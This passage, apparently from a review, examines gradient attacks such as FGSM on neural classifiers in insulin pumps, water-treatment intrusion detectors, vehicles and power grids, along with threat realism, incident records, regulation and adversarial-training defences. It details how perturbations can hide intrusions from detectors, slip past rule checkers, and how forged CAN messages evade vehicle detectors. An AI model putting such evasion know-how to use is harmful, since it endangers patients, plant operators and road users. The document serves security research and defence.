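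An attack experiment could use the same measure by perturbing the monitor's input during a run, letting the pump deliver whatever the monitor allowed, and counting how many more runs became hazardous. This would require little new equipment because the simulation software is public.

The robustness error cannot replace this count. Suppose an attack hides 47% of unsafe commands, and a hazard develops only if the monitor misses six in a row over 30 minutes. If the misses were independent, this would happen in about 1% of cases. If the attack either worked for the full 30 minutes or not at all, it would happen in 47%. Overlapping windows and a persistent attack make independence unlikely, but only a closed-loop test can show where the true figure lies between these extremes.

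False alarms could do harm in a different way. A monitor in the 2021 testbed set the dose to zero when it predicted too much insulin, and replaced the controller's command with a fixed maximum dose when it predicted too little. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues chose the fixed dose to compare monitors fairly, and a better design would adjust it to the patient. With the fixed dose, though, an attacker who could trigger a false "too little insulin" alarm would make the monitor cause an overdose. *GlucOS* (2024), which describes a security design for automated insulin delivery, notes that insulin cannot be removed from the body after delivery and that untreated severe hypoglycaemia can cause seizures or death within hours.

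Later work from the same group measured hazards in a closed loop, but under different attacks. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tested a safety system that predicts hazards and corrects the controller's commands. It prevented 92.8% of hazards caused by faults or attacks on the controller, compared with 50.9% for a rules-only method and 52.7% for a data-only method. In the main tests, they assumed that the sensor readings reaching the safety system were correct, so the 92.8% is not evidence of protection against FGSM.

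Elnawawy and colleagues also used recorded readings, but from real patients. They attacked a network that forecasts glucose, trying to make it predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low. In the system they describe, a phone app turns the forecast into a recommended dose, which the patient must approve. Because the readings were recorded, the study could not test how many patients would approve a dose that contradicted how they felt.

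### Attack detectors in two water plants

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore is a working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. A companion testbed, WADI, distributes water to consumer tanks. Jia and colleagues used recordings from both to test whether gradient perturbations could mislead neural networks used to detect intrusions.

In these detectors, a recurrent network predicts the plant's next state, rather than a label, from a short window of readings (12 seconds for SWaT). A CUSUM test then monitors the differences between predicted and actual readings. Jia and colleagues took the sign of the gradient of the prediction error, as in FGSM. They increased the error when the plant was running normally, to cause false alarms, and reduced it when the plant was under attack, to hide the attack. The SWaT test data covered four days and 36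 attacks, such as opening a valve to make a tank overflow.

In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of attack data that the detector flagged. "All channels" means the perturbation also changed valves and pumps.

| Perturbation | SWaT accuracy | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | WADI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.40% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 71.36% |
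| Sensors, 1% | 52.38% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.85% |
| Sensors, 10% | 48.78% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 49.88% |
| All channels, 1% for sensors | 51.85% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 33.28% |
| All channels, 10% for sensors | 28.84% | 0.12 | 0.84 | 32.23% |

Changing the sensor readings by 1% brought the accuracy of SWaT's detector close to that of guessing. A 10% change lowered it by less than four more percentage points.

The last row has the lowest accuracy, but the smaller 1% sensor perturbation is probably more dangerous for the plant because it hides more attacks. With that perturbation, the detector missed 47% of the attack data, up from 14% before. In the last row, recall barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.84, so the detector still flagged most of the attack data, but false alarms sharply reduced its precision.

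The fall from 89.40% to 28.84% in the last row also compares scores on two different sets of reference labels. Jia and colleagues recalculated the labels after each perturbation by checking whether sensor values were within the operators' acceptable ranges, and they warn that large perturbations can change the result. The share of data labelled "under attack", calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, was about 60% for the unperturbed data but only 11% for the strongest perturbation. The 1% sensor result does not have this problem, since the share stayed at about 60%.

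SWaT's rule checker applies 23 rules and caught 88.12% of the strongest gradient-based perturbations, restoring accuracy to 86.11%. Of the perturbations caught, 71.28% had broken the same rule, and seven rules were never broken. A further-optimised attack that also satisfied the rules lowered accuracy again, to 39.56%. Fixed rules are therefore a much weaker defence against an attacker who takes them into account than against one who ignores them. WADI had no rule checker, so there is no comparable result for it.

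An alarm from the rule checker defeats an attacker who is trying to hide an intrusion, but it helps one who wants to cause false alarms during normal operation. The 88.12% combines both cases.

Jia and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell perturbed data from original data. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network at this task on SWaT, where guessing would be right half the time.

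| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All channels, 1% | All channels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 99% | 99% | 78% | 96% |
| Sensors, 10% | 50% | 99% | 54% | 64% |
| All channels, 1% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| All channels, 10% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A detector trained on large perturbations often failed completely on small ones. Jia and colleagues conclude that such a defence is hard to design without knowing the attack. Their results are more encouraging than that, because a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the smallest perturbation scored 99% on all four kinds, and the same method scored 100% on WADI.

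Even 99% may not be enough in practice. Half of the test data was perturbed, but in a working plant almost none would be. If the detector checked one reading a second and wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. Also, no one designed a perturbation to evade these new detectors.

None of the wrong outputs fed back into the plant, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the attack could cause a breakdown. The perturbation itself probably would not cause one. A 1% change in a tank level that normally stays below 1,100 mm is at most about 11 mm, which might make a pump switch slightly early or late. The damage would come from the intrusion that the perturbation hides, and would depend on how long the operators failed to notice it and whether the plant's other protections stopped the overflow or burst pipe first.

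### A trajectory predictor in an Audi Q8

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested FGSM on a full-size car at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. The models they attacked predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps instead of classifying inputs, and the researchers measured the prediction errors in metres.

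Each model took 97 numbers as input. Four described the car's motion, and three described its position in the lane and the lane's curvature. Another 80 were divided into ten slots of eight, one slot for each of the ten nearest road users, and the last ten indicated which slots were in use. The car's software calculated these numbers from its laser scanner, cameras and positioning system while it drove. The perturbation changed the numbers after the software had calculated them, so the attacker would need access to that software.

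Without an attack, the predicted paths were typically within 8 cm of the true ones. FGSM raised the average error along the path by 1.0 to 1.5 m. The table gives the increase in error at the final point, in metres, for FGSM and ten-step PGD.

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.84 / 5.24 | 1.87 / 7.93 | 1.84 / 5.80 |
| Transformer | 1.84 / 6.73 | 1.86 / 5.30 | 1.84 / 6.75 |
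| Adversarial imitation | 1.84 / 5.79 | 2.90 / 7.91 | 1.86 / 5.21 |

The third model has the same design as the MLP, but its training also used feedback from a second network that classified paths as the model's or a human's. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the choice of model strongly affects robustness, but the table doesn't support ranking the models. FGSM had almost the same effect in eight of the nine cases, and under PGD the transformer had the largest increase in error at crossings 1 and 3 but the smallest at crossing 2.

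A larger problem is that the attack used the same ε, 0.05, for all 97 numbers in their original units. If the units are the usual ones, this changes a nearby car's position by only 5 cm and a speed by only 0.05 m/s. But for curvature, measured in 1/m, 0.05 is the difference between a straight road and a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed such a bend at 36 km/h for two seconds would end up about 9 m to the side of the straight road.

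Much of the error may therefore have come from the curvature input. If so, the models may have responded sensibly to a false description of the road, which would be a different weakness from the one FGSM usually exposes. The nearly identical FGSM results for different models fit this explanation but do not prove it. Mohan and colleagues plan to attack groups of inputs separately, which would show whether it is right.

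The car drove normally while the models ran alongside, and their predictions never reached its controls, so an error of 8 m in a predicted path did not move the car. If the predictions had controlled the car, the next one would have started from a new position a fraction of a second later and could have corrected the error or added to it. Mohan and colleagues found that many of the wrong paths were smooth enough for a car to follow, although they left the lane or overshot the turn. A safety check that tests only for impossible accelerations might miss them.

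### Experiments that closed the loop

An obvious measure of harm for a vehicle is whether it leaves its track. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) gives leaving the track as an example of the unsafe behaviour that tests should look for, and reports tests of perturbations in a simulator and on a physical robot. The perturbations come from a search for weaknesses rather than from FGSM.

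In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used FGSM to attack small robot cars while they were driving. The cars used a neural network to find a target point on the road from a camera image, then steered towards it. Each attack run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. With FGSM, the steering differed from its normal average by 0.272 on the system's own scale, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack.

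This is good evidence that the perturbations changed how the car steered, but the perturbations were large. The researchers used ε = 1 after rescaling each colour by its standard deviation, so every pixel could change by more than a fifth of the full brightness range. Random noise in the camera image produced a steering deviation of 0.196, so the gradient may account for only part of the effect.

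PGD produced a larger deviation of 0.419, but this is weak evidence of how well iterative attacks work, because most of the perturbation was random. Each run started from a random perturbation of up to ±1 and then took ten gradient steps of 0.01, which could move each input by at most 0.1. Calculating the perturbation on the car's own computer reduced the camera's frame rate by 68.5%.

Steering deviation is an imperfect measure of danger. A car that has drifted towards the edge needs to steer differently from normal to get back, and the measure includes this correction in the attack's effect. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not measure collisions, lane departures or the car's true path.

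Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, also used a small robot car, which sent its camera images to a remote server for processing. At ε = 0.04, FGSM reduced the share of objects that the server detected from 68% to 46%, and PGD reduced it to 15%. However, they tested the car's driving only with delayed and lost network messages. They suggest that perception attacks would make the driving worse, which is reasonable but untested. Without an attack, the car stopped at all three stop signs, even though the detector missed about a third of the objects in the test images. A car approaching a sign takes many images of it, so it can still stop if the detector misses the sign in one of them.

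FGSM's physical effect is clearest in a simulated power grid. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network to operate batteries, solar inverters and other equipment on a standard 123-node model of a local grid. Once an hour, the network estimated the value of each available action and chose the one with the highest, much as a classifier chooses a label. The attack altered the voltage readings to push the network towards the action with the lowest estimated value, and the simulator then calculated the resulting voltages.

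Over 50 simulated days, the grid had 650 violations of its voltage limits without an attack, 3,000 with FGSM and 5,437 with PGD. The network's average reward, however, fell further with FGSM (from −7.11 to −23.34) than with PGD (to −19.96). The reward also includes energy losses and the cost of switching equipment, so ranking the attacks by reward alone would make FGSM appear more dangerous than PGD.

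The perturbations were again large. Voltages had to stay within 5% of their normal value, while the attack could apparently change each reading by 10%. A normal voltage could therefore look well outside the limits, and even a conventional controller might respond badly. Chung and Zhang's comparison of attacks does not include random errors of the same size, so it's hard to say how much of the increase is due to the gradient. The simulation also covers only voltage and does not estimate damage to equipment or loss of supply.

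In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), small changes to the controllers' observations similarly raised the average safety penalty per run in simulated robots from at most 0.7 to between 69 and 267. The attack was more elaborate than FGSM, and simulated safety penalties don't measure injuries. But the controllers had been trained specifically to avoid unsafe states, so the result shows that such training is not enough by itself.

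None of these closed-loop experiments attacked a classifier that, like the insulin monitors, labels windows of sensor data. The power-grid case is the closest match, because its neural network takes numerical measurements as input and selects from a fixed set of actions.

### What can stop an error, or make it worse

A changed output may have no physical effect if another part of the system corrects it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on self-driving software in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time. Those attacks could still fail to affect the complete system, which also tracked objects over time and planned a route.

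Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated some of these corrections in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025). They connected OpenPilot, driver-assistance software with over 10,000 users, to a driving simulator and added emergency braking, limits on commands and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. They directly inserted errors into the software's estimates of distance and road curvature, matching the size of errors that earlier attacks had caused, and did not run FGSM.

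Under their braking rule, the effect of an attack depends on where the emergency brake gets its data. The brake first acts when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 50 mph behind another at 30 mph reaches this threshold at a gap of about 53 m. If an attack makes the gap look 38 m longer and the brake uses the same false estimate, it acts at a true gap of about 15 m. That could still be enough if the car ahead keeps its speed, but it leaves little room if that car brakes. A driver who first noticed the danger at that point would be too late, because the gap shrinks by 22 m in 2.5 seconds. A brake with its own radar would act at 53 m regardless of the attack.

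Chen and colleagues found that basic safety mechanisms and alert drivers could prevent accidents better than some machine-learning defences. Attacks on steering were harder to stop than attacks on following distance. They also found conflicts between safety mechanisms, so adding another one does not always make the car safer.

Safety logic can turn a brief error into a hazard. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), controllers braked for false obstacles as their specifications required, which increased the risk of a rear-end collision. When a real obstacle disappeared from the sensor data and came back, the controller treated it as new and restarted its estimate of the danger. Small errors could also cause repeated braking if they moved a value back and forth across a threshold. In such a system, the timing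 of errors can matter more than their size, and neither ε nor the share of changed labels measures timing.

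## What deployed systems show about who could mount such an attack

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers running FGSM had the model on their own computers and could change its input directly. Someone attacking a working insulin pump or car would first have to get access to both the model and its input, and would have little reason to do so if a simpler attack did the same harm.

### FGSM compared with a plain false reading

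An FGSM attacker needs the model's parameters, or a substitute model close enough to predict most of the gradient's signs correctly. The attacker must also see the current sensor readings, because the gradient depends on them, and change many of them by small chosen amounts before the classifier processes them. Vassilev and colleagues list knowledge of a model separately from control of its input, but an FGSM attacker can do little with only one of them.

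An attacker who can overwrite a glucose sensor's readings can cause harm without computing gradients. If a patient's glucose is 70 mg/dL, a false reading of 250 would lead the controller to give more insulin, and a monitor that takes the same false value as input would probably label the dose safe.

| | FGSM | Plain false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the classifier | Parameters or a good substitute | None |
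| Knowledge of current readings | The window being classified | Little or none |
| Control of the input | Small chosen changes to many values, on time | One believable value, held for a while |
| What is likely to stop it | Wrong signs, bad timing, preprocessing | Range checks, rule checkers, a second sensor |

FGSM has an advantage where a check, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change, would catch a large false reading. A shift of 4 mg/dL would pass that check. But it would also leave the controller's dose almost unchanged, so the missed alarm does harm only alongside a controller fault or a second attack. Neither would be needed if the attack targeted a classifier whose label can trigger a dose directly, such as a meal detector.

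### Obtaining the model

Attackers can sometimes obtain the model behind a deployed system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise in which Microsoft's security team entered an internal network with a valid account and copied a model file and its training data. The team prepared adversarial inputs offline and used them successfully on the live service. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about classifiers that look for intrusions in network traffic, states that a real attacker has no white-box access to a deployed model's gradients, but the Microsoft exercise shows that this is too strong as a general rule.

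Models that ship inside a product can be easier for an attacker to obtain. In another case in the catalogue, researchers extracted neural networks from Android apps and identified 54 apps, some of them safety-critical, into which they could insert a hidden trigger. They did not use FGSM, but the extracted networks would have let them do so. A dosing network in a phone app might be exposed in the same way.

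An attacker can also succeed without knowing the model's parameters. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's malware detectors by training a substitute model on files the detector had labelled. They computed perturbations from the substitute's gradients, and most of the altered files escaped detection. This approach would be harder to use against a glucose monitor. A malware detector will label as many files as someone submits, but a sensor that reports every five minutes produces only 288 readings a day. Earlier experiments also found that perturbations often fail to transfer when the substitute's data come from a different sensor position.

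The Microsoft exercise also gives a reason to doubt that model theft is the main danger. An intruder who can copy files from the network that runs a plant may be able to damage the plant without attacking its classifier.

### Writing to a vehicle's network

Most cars connect their internal computers through a controller area network (CAN). *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) notes that older CANs have no message authentication, so a computer that receives a reading cannot verify which device sent it. An attacker who controls one connected computer can therefore alter digital readings precisely, without disturbing a physical sensor.

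The core rules of CAN XL, the next version of the standard, keep every known weakness of the older versions, and researchers also found seven new flaws, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026). They confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network. An attacker could intercept and replace messages, take a computer offline, or send different information to different computers. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet. The researchers proposed changes to the standard along with message authentication.

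For these attacks, the attacker must already control a computer on the vehicle's network, and the study did not find that CAN XL offers a way in. But the flaws do affect FGSM's requirement for live access, since an attacker with that control can both read the sensor messages and change them.

An attacker who can falsify sensor readings has less need for FGSM. In tests by ud din and colleagues, false readings pushed a simulated electric car 2.51 m out of its lane and evaded five intrusion detectors. The attacker needed no knowledge of the car's dynamics or the detectors, and the researchers call the usual assumption of privileged knowledge unrealistic. The tests involved conventional control rather than a classifier of sensor windows, but they remove one argument for FGSM, that an attacker needs the target's gradients to stay hidden.

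### Steering a sensor from outside

An attacker with no access to the network can try to influence the sensor. The best figures for precision come from radar. Kurniawan and colleagues cite an experiment in which inexpensive tags of engineered material manipulated a radar's estimate of distance with 97% accuracy, of angle with 96% and of speed with 91%. If 97% means an average error of 3%, a false distance of 50 m would be off by about 1.5 m. That is precise enough to create a false obstacle, but much coarser than the 5 cm changes in position allowed in the attack on the Audi's trajectory predictor.

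Motion sensors also respond to outside signals. Security researchers have used sound to bias the accelerometers in phones and fitness trackers, and in some cases to steer their output. Doing this is much easier than changing every reading in a window according to a gradient. No study in Kurniawan and colleagues' survey had made such gradient-based changes physically on a wearable sensor.

The effect of an attacker's imprecision depends on its kind. FGSM lowered the 300-input alarm's score to −0.3 by moving each input by 0.1. If every change also had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the change itself, the final score would vary by only about 0.09, and the alarm would almost always stay silent. The attack can therefore succeed even when the attacker controls the size of each change poorly.

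Poor timing may defeat such an attack. If the alarm's weights alternate in sign from one reading to the next, a perturbation that arrives one reading late has nearly every sign wrong and makes the alarm more likely to sound. The bearing classifiers took 12,000 readings a second, and sound travels about 3 cm between readings, so moving the sound source by that distance would be enough to cause this error. A glucose sensor takes a reading only every five minutes, which makes the timing much easier. Timing also matters far less when the weights keep the same sign over long stretches, so a classifier that responds smoothly to the signal is easier to attack physically.

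An attacker does not generally need to deliver every input value to the model exactly as computed, although some security specialists treat this as a requirement. Hammel's 2024 conference slides list "bit-perfect input" as a condition for attacks such as FGSM. They include an altered stop sign that a network read as a speed limit from the original file but as a stop sign, with 97.6% confidence, from a photograph. In Kurakin and colleagues' larger test, however, most FGSM perturbations still worked after the images were photographed. Whether a perturbation survives depends on its size and how it was made.

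### What the incident records contain

MITRE grades the attack techniques in its catalogue by how far they have got in practice. In the July 2026 release, modifying an input by hand has the grade "Realized", meaning that real attackers have used it. White-box optimisation, which includes FGSM, and computing a perturbation on a substitute model both have the lower grade "Demonstrated". In cases 7 to 34 of the catalogue, the gradient-based attacks are all exercises by researchers or companies' own security teams. None targeted a classifier of sensor signals like those from a pump or a water plant.

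Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. The database also contains research demonstrations, so an entry is not evidence of a crime. In *Incident 159*, for example, the security laboratory Tencent Keen misled a Tesla's lane recognition, and Tesla questioned whether the attack was practical. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes a Tesla demonstration from March 2019 that used stickers on the surface of a closed course.

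A wider search had similar results. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 for confirmed events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. Six incidents met all the conditions, and none was a gradient attack on sensor data. They included users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse and a $77 million fraud that defeated face recognition in a Chinese tax system. Another 27 partly met the conditions, and most of those were demonstrations without malicious intent.

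Tuovinen and Halunen believe the problem is currently small, but they expect that their search missed some incidents. Databases define an AI vulnerability loosely, and general cybersecurity databases have no easy way to pick out attacks on AI. Sensor attacks are also harder to investigate than forged photographs, which remain available for inspection. A pump or a machine may not store the exact window of sensor data that its classifier received, and without that window an investigator cannot recompute the label.

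The incident records are fairly good evidence that such attacks are not common, because many attacks would probably have produced at least one confirmed case. They are much weaker evidence that nobody has made a single careful attempt. In 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* that the threats to AI in self-driving cars were known only from theory and controlled experiments, and warned that wider automation could quickly change this. For gradient attacks on sensor classifiers, the incident records still contain only experiments.

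### Why practitioners doubt the threat

Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a research seminar in July 2022, which opened with the results of a large survey of machine-learning practitioners by Kathrin Grosse and others. When asked about securing their models, practitioners had replied, "Why do so?" Several seminar participants from industry added that real attackers guess. Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for evidence of what attackers do.

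A cybersecurity company gave researchers data from a working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which it passed to human experts. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers identified 100 pages that tried to evade detection, using old methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In MITRE's account of the case, altered logos got past the model that checks for brand imitation, but other parts of the system still flagged the sites.

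The sample contained only pages about which the phishing detector was unsure. A gradient attack such as FGSM can produce wrong answers with high confidence, as one did with the insulin monitor, and a page that fooled the detector this way would not have reached the experts. The study is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks, but it could easily have missed anyone using gradients.

The argument based on the resources an attack requires is stronger. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation method. An attacker who values time might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, yet research papers usually count only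 queries or computation. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human work.

Deployed systems also have more parts than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam detection, another of the team's cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on many queries. Because few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom and the result is delayed, an attacker learns little from each attempt.

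Phishing and spam are still an imperfect guide to pumps and water plants. A fraudster sends thousands of messages and profits if a few get through, which favours cheap methods. Someone who wants to damage one plant may spend far more on a single attempt. The best-known case of that kind nevertheless points the same way. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, hid the damage by replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators. Its makers had ample resources, and a recording was enough. (They did not face a neural-network monitor, so they had no use for a gradient.)

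### A threat, a test or a distraction

Those who consider FGSM a realistic threat can argue that someone has already met each of its requirements separately. Microsoft's team copied a model, vehicle networks let one compromised computer rewrite messages, and the attack requires computing only one gradient. Better checks on sensor data may also drive attackers towards small perturbations. The water plant's rule checker did far worse against an attack designed to satisfy its rules. On this view, a defender who waits for a recorded incident will wait too long, because a successful perturbation may look like noise.

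Others value FGSM as a test, regardless of what attackers do. A monitor's developer already has its parameters and can change its input, so does not face the attacker's difficulties. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and help evaluate defences. CERN's test of its beam-loss classifier did not assume an attacker. Someone without access to gradients may also be able to exploit a weakness found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real adversaries may not compute gradients, but notes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones.

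Those who call FGSM a distraction argue that other threats deserve attention first. RAND, a US research organisation, studied attacks meant to hide objects from military systems and concluded that they pose less risk than academic work implies, because they require a great deal of knowledge and cheaper, more effective methods often exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) adds that real attackers must defeat a whole system and need not keep their changes imperceptible. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed MITRE's cases and questioned who would want to repeat the attacks that academics had carried out on real products. An operator whose sensor messages have no authentication would gain little from a more robust neural network.

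Whether the first view or the third is right depends largely on which protections a system already has. Working message authentication stops an outsider from altering readings on the network at all, so it blocks both the crude attack and FGSM. Plausibility checks, such as range checks and rule checkers, stop mainly the crude attack. FGSM is therefore most attractive against a system with good plausibility checks and poor authentication, provided the attacker can also get the model or a close substitute. Where both protections are missing, as in many older vehicles, the third view seems right.

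Running FGSM on a model takes minutes, so testing is worthwhile regardless of who could mount an attack. A developer may still decide against a particular defense, because making the model withstand the attack may lower its accuracy on ordinary data. Patients could be worse off with a monitor that misses more real hazards in order to resist an attack nobody has mounted.

### What official texts ask for

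The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, is voluntary guidance and sets no acceptable level of risk. It recommends that developers evaluate a defence against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, so an FGSM result alone would not be enough. CERT/CC advises adversarial training and testing for any model that must accept hostile input, but acknowledges that it knows of no specific practical solution.

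Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their technical measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples. The article does not specify an ε, attack method or pass mark. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate EU legislation.

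The main cybersecurity texts for road vehicles govern how manufacturers manage security and leave the choice of tests to them. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, and Dede and colleagues recommend it as a basis for securing the supply chain. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to assess individual threats. As ud din and colleagues summarise it, the feasibility of an attack depends on the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. White-box FGSM on a moving car requires a lot of all three, so a manufacturer following the standard could reasonably rank it as less feasible than simply replacing messages. That ranking would have to change if the manufacturer published the model or shipped it in an easily extracted form.

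## Defences tested by experiment: training, filtering and detection

The obvious response to a failed FGSM test is to retrain the classifier on the inputs that fooled it. A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to clean or reject perturbed inputs before they reach it. Most published defences work well against the attack their designers had in mind, but many fail against attacks designed to get past them. Few studies on sensor data have tested defences against such attacks.

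### Training on perturbed inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a defence, adversarial training, in the same paper as the attack. They trained a network on a mixture of two losses:

α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x + ε · sign(g))

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss on the FGSM version of the same input, with the correct label unchanged. They set α to 0.5 and recomputed the perturbations throughout training so that the examples always targeted the current network.

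For the 300-input alarm, FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the score of its unsafe window from 1.2 to −0.3, which raises the loss from 0.26 in the first term to 0.85 in the second. Training can reduce the loss in the second term by making the alarm rely on inputs that separate the classes more clearly, or by shrinking weights that add little.

On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, this training cut the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so a check for low confidence would have missed many of them. The training also reduced error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%.

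Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, because random changes mostly cancel out and so rarely give the network a difficult example. The error under FGSM was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

In the 2014 results, perturbations computed on the old network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than perturbations computed on the retrained network itself. This should have been a warning, because an attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without it. It may have been an early case of gradient masking.

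### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term *catastrophic overfitting* for a failure in which a network trained on FGSM attacks resists them but has almost no resistance to PGD. They trained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 8/255 and attacked each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
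|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Same, with a step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Same, with a step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Adding a random starting point raised robustness from none to a fair amount. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to the size of the perturbation. Plain FGSM moves every input by the full ε. With a random starting point and a step of ε, clipping reduces the average change to 0.75ε, and a smaller change stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds. The average rises to 0.86ε for a step of 1.25ε and to the full ε for a step of 2ε, where the table shows robustness collapsing again.

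The random start only partly solved the problem. At ε = 16/255, training with it gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on PGD. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delays the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to about the 70th.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network with plain FGSM training and saved copies at short intervals. Accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Between two copies 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who tracked only accuracy on unaltered images and under FGSM would have thought the model was improving.

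Pan also measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the network's weights to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by a relative 70% or so, or more. Minimising this loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average.

*SORA* (2026) groups the later remedies by strategy. Some add more noise to the starting point, some adjust the step size for each example, and others penalise the abnormal examples that one study identified as a source of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to react to. In this view, the network learns to recognise the FGSM pattern instead of learning more reliable features.

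Pan's own remedy is to test the network with PGD after every pass and, if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best, replace the weights with their running average. In one run, this threshold gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one pass later and the same run ended at 7.94%. Over four runs, the method averaged 50.45%, almost the same as the best PGD-trained network in the comparison (50.49%), in about half the training time.

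The remedy needs a modified training loss because the running average also drifts under plain FGSM training. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that the failure rate could be as high as 53% even though none of the four collapsed.

### Training on PGD

PGD training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the largest loss that any perturbation within ε can cause, averaged over the training examples. Nobody can compute that largest loss exactly for a big network, so PGD estimates it. Each step needs its own gradient, so N-step training takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, while FGSM training takes about twice as long.

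Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with an earlier published PGD result of 45.80%, which took 4,966 minutes. But when they gave PGD training the same speed-ups as their own method, it was 4.6 points more robust. There seems to be little reason to give up those points for a sensor classifier. A monitor that reads six time steps of a few channels should train quickly with either method, so FGSM training would save little time while adding a significant risk of silent collapse.

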